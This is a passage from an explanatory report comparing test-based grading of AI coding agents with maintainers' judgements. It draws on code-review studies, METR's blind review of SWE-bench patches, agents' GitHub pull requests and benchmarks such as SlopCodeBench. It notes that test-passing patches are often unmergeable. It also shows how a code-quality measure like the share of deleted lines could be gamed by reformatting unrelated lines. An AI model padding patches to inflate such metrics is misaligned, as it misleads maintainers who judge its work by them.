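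The ratio therefore describes the faults that remain after testing. This makes it more useful for judging an agent trained on tests, because the reward already covers the faults those tests catch. But the number itself does not carry over to such an agent, because a company's quick trial of its features leaves more functional faults than a thorough test suite would, and an agent may not make the same mix of mistakes as a person.

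### Changes that are supposed to alter nothing

A refactoring rearranges code without changing what it does, so tests that passed before should still pass, and a reviewer has to judge it mainly on other grounds. In *Why Do Developers Reject Refactorings in Open-Source Projects?*, Pantiuchina, Lin and colleagues (2022) analysed 330 refactoring pull requests that 207 Java projects had rejected, and surveyed 267 developers.

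About three-quarters of the developers agreed that reviewers often reject refactorings for introducing bugs or breaking compatibility with other programs. More than half also said they often saw rejections because the new version was harder to read, was more complex or didn't follow the project's conventions. 68% agreed that projects often turn refactorings down because the risk outweighs the benefit. Reviewers at one project preferred stable but badly written code to well-written code that might be unstable.

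The individual cases show how much a reviewer may need to know:

- A contributor to the data system Druid split a new class off from an existing one called `Granularity`. The maintainers refused it because they were moving towards a single concept of granularity. Nobody could have learned that from the code alone.
- A contributor to Apache Eagle, a monitoring tool, replaced low-level text handling with a more readable method. The reviewer refused because the existing code ran more than ten times as fast, and the program had to process large volumes of logs.
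- A contributor to Spoon, a tool for analysing Java code, merged two conditions into one shorter statement. The original author objected that he had written the longer version deliberately because he found it easier to read.

The Druid case is about design fit, meaning whether a patch solves the problem where and how the project's structure calls for. A verifier would need access to the maintainers' plans to judge it correctly. In the Eagle case, readability conflicts with speed, and the right answer depends on how people use the program. The Spoon case may have no right answer, since another maintainer could reasonably have preferred the shorter version.

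### Reasons outside the code

Some rejections have nothing to do with how good a patch is. Tao and colleagues added reasons from their survey and from earlier research to the 12 in the table, and arrived at 30 in five categories. Two categories cover the patch itself: problems with the implementation or solution (nine reasons), and code that is difficult to read or maintain (13). The other three categories cover the situation around it:

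- **Project focus.** The patch deals with something obsolete or of no central interest to the project.
- **Schedule.** It is not urgent, it holds up other work, or it arrives too late in the release cycle.
- **Communication and trust.** The writer does not answer questions, did not discuss the idea first, or lacks a reputation with the reviewers.

Tao and colleagues give no frequencies for the added reasons, but a later study suggests that such circumstances are common. In *Why is my code change abandoned?*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2019) read the discussions of 1,459 abandoned changes from Eclipse, LibreOffice, OpenStack and Qt. The largest group, 40.78%, duplicated other changes, often because two people had fixed the same problem without knowing of each other. Another 14.60% were abandoned because the contributor stopped replying or nobody wanted to review the change. Submission mistakes,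 such as choosing the wrong branch, accounted for 10.01%. Incomplete or wrong fixes accounted for only 7.54%, compared with 22.3% of the reasons in Tao and colleagues' table.

The two studies looked at different stages, which probably explains most of that gap. A Bugzilla rejection sends a patch back for repair, and an incomplete fix is something that a writer can repair. An abandoned change is one that nobody took any further, and no amount of work on the code will save a patch for a bug that someone else has already fixed. (The duplicates do include some judgements of quality. In 12.40% of all cases, the change lost out to another one with a better solution.)

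Reputation is harder to defend as a reason for rejecting a patch. Five developers in Tao and colleagues' survey called the writer's expertise and reputation important, and developers in the refactoring study reported rejections because the contributor was not well known. They also described reviewers who dislike changes to code they consider their own. In many projects, one such objection could be enough to block a patch, since Rigby and colleagues found that any core developer can veto a contribution where developers share a repository.

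Rejection is an unreliable label for bad code because the same patch might have been accepted a month earlier or from a different contributor.

### When reviewers disagree

If two reviewers give opposite verdicts on a patch, a verifier cannot match both of them. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens in two projects of OpenStack, a platform for cloud computing, and two of Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Reviewers there score each version of a patch. A score of +1 or −1 expresses an opinion. Only core members can give +2, which approves the patch, or −2, which blocks it. Between 15% and 37% of patches with more than one reviewer received both a positive and a negative score on the same version.

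That range overstates the disagreement. Hirao and colleagues read 630 of the patches whose opposing scores were only +1 and −1, and found no real conflict in 407 of them (65%). Typically, one reviewer had noticed a problem that the other had missed. Such reviewers may have the same standards, and would often agree after a second look. When one core member approved a patch and another blocked it, the conflict was nearly always real, but this happened in only about 0.4% to 1.4% of the patches with several reviewers.

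Some of those conflicts were about how much a patch should do. In one Qt review, a core member approved a patch and another blocked it because its scope was too narrow. They argued for five days without agreeing. The author took no part in the discussion, withdrew the patch a month later and never submitted another to that project.

Other conflicts had little to do with the code. Among the head-on cases that ended in abandonment, more than half of the concerns were external, such as a fix that had become unnecessary or a clash with the release plan. In Nova, an OpenStack project, 61% of the head-on cases that ended in a merge had no revision to address the objection. In one of these cases, a reviewer blocked a patch because it came too late in the release schedule, then lifted the block after the release. A model trained on the reviewer's first score would have learned to avoid code that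 the project later accepted.

The order of the scores also mattered. When a core member's approval came before another's veto, 43% to 58% of the patches were eventually merged, compared with 75% to 94% when the veto came first. A late approval may get a patch merged, or the writer may have addressed the objection by then. Either way, a single score from the middle of a discussion is a poor guide to the outcome.

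Reviewers on close teams may agree more. Beller and colleagues found that in ConQAT, knowing who had reviewed a piece of work did not significantly help to predict how many changes its author would make. Some ConQAT developers had worked together for more than eight years, and one credited the review process with giving them a common understanding of how to write code. But this result concerns only the number of changes, so two reviewers could still have asked for different ones.

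Many patches have only one reviewer, so nobody can check whether a second reviewer would have agreed. Such patches made up 67% of patches in Qt's core library and 84% in its programming environment.

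## How maintainers judge agents' patches that pass the tests

The reviewers in those studies were judging code written by people, much of it only lightly tested. We can learn more directly what test-based grades miss by asking maintainers whether they would merge agents' patches that have already passed the tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this kind in March 2026. Public projects provide a second kind of evidence, since people have merged or closed a great many pull requests that agents opened there. This record covers far more decisions than METR's study but contains far fewer explanations for them.

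### A blind review

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by agents and 47 of the human patches that their projects had originally merged, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents' patches came from earlier benchmark runs with five models, the oldest released in mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025.

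The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state before each fix. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, in which case METR asked them for a main reason. They also estimated how far each patch had got towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

Hiding who wrote a patch matters because reviewers seem warier of AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents rated how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for an explanation, once it had passed the project's automatic checks. For refactorings, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human one, and only 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated it lower and 39 higher. METR's maintainers may still have guessed who wrote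 some of the patches, since agents have recognisable habits and a maintainer may remember a patch the project merged.

Two choices in the study's design helped the agents. METR deleted leftover debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers not to object to missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

The maintainers mainly reviewed patches that passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted every failing patch as one they would reject. Good patches sometimes fail the tests, as the pylint task showed, so the maintainers also reviewed 31 failing patches from 27 tasks. They found a valid patch on only one of those tasks.

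### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them. Many of the rejected patches were close to acceptable. The human patches averaged about 90% for progress, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%.

If reviewers refuse a third of the patches that a project really did merge, a low acceptance rate for agents is partly the reviewers' doing. METR therefore used the human patches as the standard:

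$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{share of the model's patches accepted}}{\text{share of human patches accepted}}$$

The correction divides a model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. This is right if reviewers reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, because a model that produces a good patch half the time would then have 0.5 × 0.68 = 34% accepted. If reviewers also accept some bad patches, the correction overstates how often agents produce good ones.

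On the adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 57.6% of tasks and that maintainers accepted a patch on about 22.7%, or 33.4% after the adjustment. Before the adjustment, then, the maintainers would have merged about four in ten of the agents' test-passing patches, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human ones. METR says roughly half of the test-passing patches are unmergeable even after the adjustment, which rounds up a little from the 42% these figures imply.

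The existence of the gap is more certain than its size. With only 47 human patches, the 68% baseline has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's published error margins don't include. Varying the baseline across that range would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also differed between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx to 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so we can't tell whether their results reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's own strictness.

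The evidence that the gap is growing is even weaker. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls this part of the result only suggestive.

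### Why they refused the patches

The maintainers could choose between three kinds of objection. A patch could fail at its core function, meaning that it did not resolve the issue or had bugs. It could break other code. Or it could have poor code quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Some refusals have no recorded reason. The mix changed from model to model:

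| Model | Patches that passed the tests | What changed in the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Starting point |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptances, but also more refusals over core function |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more acceptances; many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Anthropic models |
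| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Better code quality than Claude Opus 4 |

Part of the gap is therefore due to faulty behaviour rather than code quality. When a maintainer says that a test-passing patch doesn't resolve the issue, the tests have missed a fault like those that extra tests exposed in SWE-bench Verified.

The last three rows show more clearly what tests leave out. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost the same number of tasks, so a test-based score ranks them as near equals, but the maintainers saw a clear difference. Sonnet 4.5 had three more patches pass the benchmark's tests than Opus 4, and most of its progress was in code quality. Code quality can therefore improve without much change in the test score, though the study can't show what in Sonnet 4.5's training was responsible.

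METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes when graded by tests and 2 minutes when graded by maintainers. Sonnet 4.5's was 50 minutes by tests and 8 by maintainers. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are too similar in length for precise estimates, so METR claims only that tests overstate the horizon by a lot.

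### One attempt, with no chance to revise

METR expects that better instructions could remove many of the faults, and does not claim that the gap is a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback from a reviewer, which is seldom how people work. Reviewers often send a person's patch back for changes, as they did at Firefox, and the human patches in SWE-bench are the final versions after review. Comparing them with an agent's first draft favours the humans.

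The reviews were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers could not run linters or tests, because the projects' automatic checks don't work on such old versions of the code. The issues were years old, and the maintainers' decisions did not affect real projects. All the patches came from one benchmark and one agent set-up, and the newest model was more than a year old by December 2026.

### Larger changes

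The human-written SWE-bench patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, which gives an agent few chances to make mistakes in documentation or structure. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier study of bigger tasks, where the human patches averaged more than 500 lines.

METR's study used 18 issues from two large projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each one, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 attempts, each on a different task. Four had passed the tests, but the staff judged that none of the 15 could be merged as it stood.

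| Fault | Among 4 attempts that passed the tests | Among 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests written | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Linting, formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 | 7 |

(Two of the failing attempts were on tasks that needed no documentation.) Faults outside core function were about as common in the attempts that passed as in those that failed. If that held in a larger sample, you could learn almost nothing about the rest of the work from whether it passed the tests, but four passing attempts are too few to tell.

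One of the four has the same kind of fault as patch B in the shop. The task was to add a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji or accented letters. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, but it checked the types of its inputs unnecessarily and counted characters with new code, although the project already had a function for that. METR estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes, the shortest time for any attempt.

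On average, the reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes to make an attempt mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the time the whole job took a maintainer, so the agent's work had some value, but less than "passed" suggests. These are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and tests. But the agent had been instructed to run any linting steps, and 11 of the 15 attempts still had linting faults.

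The 2025 study had no human patches for comparison and did not hide the author from the reviewers, so its score of zero out of 15 does not measure how much worse agents do on large tasks. The same reviewers might have rejected some human patches too.

### Agents' pull requests in public projects

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Most studies of this dataset use only projects with more than 100 stars, which are bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. That leaves 33,596 pull requests in the original release and 71,677 in a later one, which adds a sixth agent, Google's Jules, and runs to October 2025.

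Agents do much better in these records than in METR's study. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 85.8% of closed pull requests from Codex, 82.6% from people, 74.6% from Cursor, 71.3% from Claude Code, 55.5% from Devin and 55.0% from Copilot. Codex opened two-thirds of the agents' pull requests in this sample, so it dominates the overall merge rate for agents, which is about 77% with Codex and about 58% without it. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) warns that patterns in the pooled data can differ from those within each agent's data.

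A high merge rate may reflect who does the merging more than the quality of the code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 patches in which agents tried to make software run faster or use fewer resources. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the person running them. Of the pull requests that were merged, that same person merged 81% for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. Copilot, Devin and Jules open pull requests from their own accounts, so someone else has to decide whether to merge them.

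People who merged their own agent's work often did so quickly. Of 306 such merges, 209 came within an hour, and 97% of those 209 have no written comments. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves, took four minutes to merge a Codex patch that was supposed to cache some data. The patch never stores the data, so the program still recomputes it every time.

Even when an agent's pull request is merged without comment, the person running the agent may have read the code and asked for several revisions before submitting it, and may have thrown away worse attempts. The record on GitHub contains none of that. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that only 39.7% of the agents' pull requests drew a review or comment from another account, and 24.2% drew a formal review.

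### Rejections without a reason

Rejections are also hard to interpret. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by hand, all from projects with at least 500 stars, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. They found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% ended for workflow reasons, such as a duplicate, a long silence or a test submission. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

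The true share of agent failures could therefore be from 35.7%, if none of the unexplained rejections were the agent's fault, to 68.8%, if all were. Peralta and colleagues identified failures by looking for failed checks, failed tests and comments saying that a change did not work, so they can also miss problems in code that works. Patch B works and passes its tests, so if a maintainer had closed it without comment, it would have been counted as unexplained.

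Other researchers found even less explanation for the rejections. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, read rejected pull requests from Claude Code. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read rejected bug fixes from four agents. The table compares their results with those of the studies already mentioned.

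| Study | Rejections by agents read | No clear reason | Most common stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 64.1% | The project chose another solution (12.0%) |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33.1% | Clear agent failure, all kinds together (35.7%) |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 69.0% | The project chose another solution (9.2%) |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49.3% | Inactivity (17.3%) |
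| Qi and colleagues | 480 | 61% | Inactivity (9%) |

The figures differ partly because the researchers accepted different things as a reason for rejection. Peralta and colleagues counted a failed automatic check, for example, while Nakashima and colleagues relied on the discussion. People's pull requests are often rejected without explanation too. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 62.4% of the 109 rejected ones they read.

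"Inactivity" often reflects the agent's settings rather than a decision about the code. Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without a response. It closed one at the scheduling service Cal.com one second after posting a notice of the closure, and no person had ever commented on it. Among the bug fixes that Abujadallah and colleagues read, 7.5% ended because the agent broke down or became unreachable, more than the 5.6% that reviewers had called incorrect or incomplete.

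Maintainers rarely cite poor design when they reject a pull request. Nakashima and colleagues found it given as the reason for five of the 545 rejected pull requests by agents and six of the 109 by people. The difference is more likely because reviewers explain design faults to colleagues but close agents' pull requests without explanation than because agents design better than people.

### Checking the decisions against the code

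When a patch is meant to make a program faster, researchers can run the old and new versions and check whether the maintainer's decision matched the result. Qi and colleagues did this for rejected patches whose descriptions reported a measured improvement, and got 23 of them to run. The claimed improvement held up in six cases and partly held up in four. The other 13 patches showed no improvement. One patch for the build tool Rsbuild was described as making a function two to seven times as fast, but it made the function slower at every size they tried.

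They also ran 30 merged patches. Eighteen delivered the claimed speedup, three sped up the code by less than claimed, and nine gave no significant speedup or slowed the code down. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs that the tests did not cover. The researchers chose the two samples differently and judged them by different rules, so the success rates are not comparable. But each group contains both real improvements and failures, so merge and rejection decisions are noisy labels for training agents, even for a property as measurable as speed.

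How often a project had merged agents' pull requests in the past predicted whether it would accept a patch better than the patch itself did. Projects that had merged few of their earlier agent pull requests accepted about 33% of the performance patches, while those that had merged nearly all of them accepted 84%. Dautovi and Wu (2026) likewise note in *VeeReview* that merging depends on reviewers' attention, the project's policy and who knows whom.

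One difference between merged and rejected patches remained when Qi and colleagues compared patches by the same agent or within the same project. Deletions made up 0.26 of the changed lines in merged patches and 0.15 in rejected ones. Maintainers may prefer patches that replace code to patches that only add to it. Patch A in the shop replaces one line with another, so its share of deletions is 0.5, while patch B's workaround only adds lines and has a share of 0. As a measure of quality, though, this share would be easy to game. Reformatting 40 unrelated lines brings patch B's share close to 0.5 too, because each reformatted line counts as one deletion and one addition.

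A merge is also weak evidence that a patch won't need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and compared them with merged human work in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' merges. At the time of merging, the merges that would need fixing looked almost the same as the rest.

### Revisions and comments

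The changes and comments people make during review are better evidence about the code than whether it was merged. Watanabe and colleagues compared 567 Claude Code pull requests with 567 that the same developers had made without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the first group and 91.0% of the second. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of the others were merged without revision. When Claude Code's were revised, the changes were most often bug fixes (47.7%), followed by documentation (29.0%), refactoring (27.1%) and code style (23.4%), with some serving several purposes. So reviewers and developers regularly corrected agents' code, but only 4.4% of the rejections gave a technical fault as the reason.

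Peralta and colleagues also found that reviewers had requested or made changes in 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests. These changes were commonly to add missing tests or follow the project's conventions, and less often to fix the core function. For Copilot's pull requests, the share was 59.2%.

In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) looked for review comments that depend on knowing the rest of the project. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one, a reviewer pointed out that the project already had a function more commonly used for the job than the one the agent had described. The method misses many such comments, so the real share is probably higher. They were more common in larger projects, on both agents' and people's pull requests, and Farrag found no firm evidence that this pattern differed between the two. These comments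 concern how well a change fits the project's design, and no test could have produced them.

### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

Suppose an agent had written patch B for a real shop. In METR's study, a maintainer would have had to read it, decide whether to accept it, and choose a reason, probably code quality. On GitHub, the person who ran the agent might merge it four minutes later. A maintainer might close it without comment, or ask for the fix to go into `shipping.py` and merge the corrected version. If nobody looked at it, it might be closed automatically after a week. The public record could therefore show the same patch as merged or rejected.

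METR's maintainers accepted about four in ten test-passing patches, while public projects merge more than half of what most agents submit. The public rates are higher largely because they include patches that people selected, revised and often merged themselves, as well as easier work such as documentation.

METR's results are the better evidence about code quality because maintainers in the main review read only patches that had passed the tests, and METR asked them to explain each refusal, though they did not always do so. The results show that maintainers would reject many patches that get a perfect score from a test-based reward, partly for faults that no test of behaviour could detect. However, the results depend on the judgement of four people, and they can't show how the patches would have fared after a round of comments.

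The public records show how thousands of projects treat agents' work under ordinary time pressure. They can show how much of it people revise and how often it needs fixing later, but whether a patch was merged or rejected doesn't establish whether it was well built.

### Models released since

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with the models of 2026. The forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* also complained that the review hadn't been repeated with models after Sonnet 4.5, and argued from the study that programming ability hadn't improved for over a year. A study of five models with four reviewers is too small to support that conclusion, especially as the maintainers did see better code quality in the newest model. FrontierCode covers newer models and tries to measure some of the same qualities, but scores them by rubric.

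Later merge rates are not a substitute, because they can rise even if the agents have not improved. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the rates for Claude, Copilot and Devin rose between the first and fourth quarters it compared, and suggested that development teams had become better at instructing agents and checking their work.

The best models now pass nearly all of the benchmark's tasks, so if the study were repeated on it, almost any remaining difference between their patches and the human ones would be something that maintainers notice and the tests miss. But the models may have memorised some of the human fixes, and a maintainer who accepted one of those would be approving the work of the person who first wrote it, so a fair repeat would need tasks that the models have not seen.

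## What happens when agents build on their own code

A maintainer who rejects patch B predicts that whoever changes the delivery rule next will have trouble. Tests of the shop's current behaviour can't check that prediction, but we can check it by giving an agent the code with patch B applied, asking it to raise the free-delivery threshold to 60 pounds, and testing the result. The agent will fail if it edits only the shared rule. To pass, it has to find and update every copy of the number, which means reading and editing more code than it would have after patch A. A computer can measure both the failures and the extra work caused by patch B's poor structure.

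A benchmark can measure maintainability by running code, as long as it includes a later task that builds on the earlier code. Several groups have built benchmarks this way.

### Programs that keep growing

For a benchmark named after "slop", the slang for low-quality AI output, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, wrote 36 programming problems and divided them into 196 stages, called checkpoints. Each problem has between three and eight. In one of them, the agent builds a tool for searching source code:

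1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns.
2. It must also handle JavaScript and C++.
3. It must find code by its grammatical structure as well as its text.
4. It must select pieces of code by rule and repair them automatically.
5. It must support Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that spreads details of Python throughout the program at the first checkpoint will have to rewrite much of it at the second and again at the fifth. If the agent keeps those details in one place, it can mostly add to them.

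The agent starts with the first specification and an empty folder. When it finishes, hidden tests grade the program and analysers measure the code, but the agent sees neither result. A new session then begins with the next specification and the code from the previous checkpoint, which nobody has repaired. The agent no longer has the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code alone what it did before.

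The specifications describe only what a user of the program would see, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. They don't prescribe functions, classes or files, because that would give the agent a design. Orlanski and colleagues keep the tests hidden for the same reason. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. Because one uncorrected mistake can make all the later checkpoints fail, the researchers also report a score based on the new tests alone.

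### Measuring erosion and verbosity

The benchmark also measures the code itself. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is usually one more than its number of branching points. Each function $f$ gets a mass,

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

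where CC is the cyclomatic complexity and SLOC the number of lines of source code. Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{sum of mass}(f) \text{ over functions with } \text{CC}(f) > 10}{\text{sum of mass}(f) \text{ over all functions}}$$

Suppose the search tool has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
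|---|---|---|---|
| `read_rules` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `find_matches` | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| `print_results` | 2 | 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

Only `find_matches` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 72 / 96 = 0.75. Suppose the agent then has to support three more languages. If it adds them all to `find_matches`, the function grows to 64 lines with a complexity of 20. Its mass becomes 160, and erosion rises to 160 / 184 = 0.87. If the agent instead writes a separate nine-line function for each language, with a complexity of 3, each function adds a mass of 9. Erosion then falls to 72 / 123 = 0.59, provided `find_matches` needs no new branches to call them. Both versions add almost the same amount of code.

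Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or wasteful:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that are flagged as wasteful, duplicated, or both}}{\text{all lines of code}}$$

The flags come from 137 patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that matches several patterns still counts once.

Neither measure accounts for where in a project a rule belongs. Erosion also doesn't distinguish patch A from patch B. It is zero after both because no function in the shop has a complexity near 10.

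### How the code changed

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, solved 14.8% of the checkpoints, or 28.1% when only the new tests counted. Across all models, the pass rate on each checkpoint's core requirements fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines with a complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint to 240 lines with a complexity of 92 at the eighth. The function read seven command-line options through seven near-identical pairs of branches, and the agent never wrote a helper to replace them.

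The researchers compared these programs with 473 Python projects on GitHub:

| | Agents | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Human projects decay too, and they become wordier almost as often as agents' programs do. The larger difference is that agents' code is worse and deteriorates faster. Its erosion grew about five times as fast per checkpoint as the human projects' did per sampled commit (a recorded change). This ratio is rough because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the changes between two sampled commits could be of almost any size or kind.

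These models date from spring 2026 or earlier. Kadam later ran thirteen current models on a set of benchmarks including SlopCodeBench and found that more capable models write more maintainable code.

### Asking for cleaner code

If agents write poor code only because nobody asked for better, a prompt should fix it. One of the prompts that Orlanski and colleagues tried tells the agent to avoid oversized functions, long chains of conditions, needless checks and trivial wrappers. The table shows the averages with the plain prompt and then with this one:

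| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the improvement. Its abstract gives a reduction of "up to a third" for both verbosity and erosion. That matches the verbosity results, but the erosion averages fell by 34% to 57%, and elsewhere the paper gives a maximum reduction of 62.3%.

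That doubt does not apply to the trend. Code written with the prompt started out cleaner, then usually decayed at about the same rate as code written without it. Only GPT 5.4 ended with better code than it started with. Part of the initial gain may also come from the prompt's wording, which names several habits that the two formulas penalise. In Kadam's tests, which used other measures, asking for quality in a single request increased the number of analyser warnings for every model.

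### The same task on different code

SlopCodeBench can't show that the agents failed later checkpoints because of their earlier design. Later specifications may be harder, and the program has more to do by then. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether erosion at one checkpoint predicted the pass rate and cost at the next. Its correlation with the pass rate was practically zero (−0.018), and its correlation with cost was weak (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502.

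A fairer test gives an agent the same later task on two versions of the code. Patel, Hou and colleagues ran such a test in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026). They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks, deleted the functions that the human fix for each task would change, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the rewrites that passed all the existing tests and had not already fixed the issue. The agent then tried to fix the issue twice, once with its own functions in the code and once with the human originals.

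Agents did worse building on their own code than on human code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They did better in three and equally well in one. Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the difference. The clearest sign of trouble was that the agent's code handled invalid inputs or errors slightly differently from the original. Both versions passed the same tests, so some of what looks like poor maintainability is a difference in behaviour that better tests could have caught. The human code may also have had an unfair advantage, since the models had probably seen some of it in training.

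*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes more directly. The study used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes starting both from the developers' versions of the preceding changes and from their own. With five coding systems and two models, this gave 1,996 paired results.

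On average, agents' solve rate was 5.6 points lower when they built on their own code than when they started from the developers' code. When all the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. The main reason was that about two-thirds of the time, the agents' code already failed a test from an earlier task before they started the new one. In one project, an agent split its input into lines in a way that failed the first task's hidden tests, then reused the faulty logic for the second task and failed that too. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code.

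The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task. Agents then did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). On this evidence, agents hinder later agents by leaving bugs behind, not by how they organise working code.

That conclusion covers small changes over a short period. The typical project had 1,744 lines of code, the typical human patch changed 17 of them, and each sequence ended after the third change. SlopCodeBench runs for up to eight checkpoints, which is still short compared with ten years of maintaining a program. Pan and colleagues also hid the tests, so the agents couldn't see which earlier ones were failing. In most real projects, the agents could have run the tests.

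### Checking the structure as well

A later task exposes only the design faults that make that task harder. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for particular faults instead. It uses 21 small C++ projects, each designed to elicit one kind of shortcut. Ten require a single change, and the other eleven require a series of changes to the same code. In every project, the agent's code must pass both hidden functional tests, which run the program, and hidden structural checks, which inspect the code for the shortcut.

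The projects cover nine kinds of pressure on a design. The last column gives the share of attempts that passed, across 23 combinations of model and set-up.

| Pressure | What a good change does | Projects | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change locality | Keeps a small change in one place | 3 | 48% |
| Reuse | Uses what the project already has | 3 | 32% |
| Division of responsibility | Keeps separate jobs in separate components | 2 | 15% |
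| Extension | Adds behaviour without special cases in central code | 2 | 41% |
| Interfaces | Keeps them narrow and the parts behind them interchangeable | 2 | 26% |
| Dependencies | Makes each module rely only on what it needs | 2 | 4% |
| Testability | Leaves tests in control of clocks and randomness | 3 | 45% |
| Ownership of state | Puts one component in charge of each piece of changing data | 2 | 59% |
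| Side effects | Keeps logging and file access out of the core logic | 2 | 48% |

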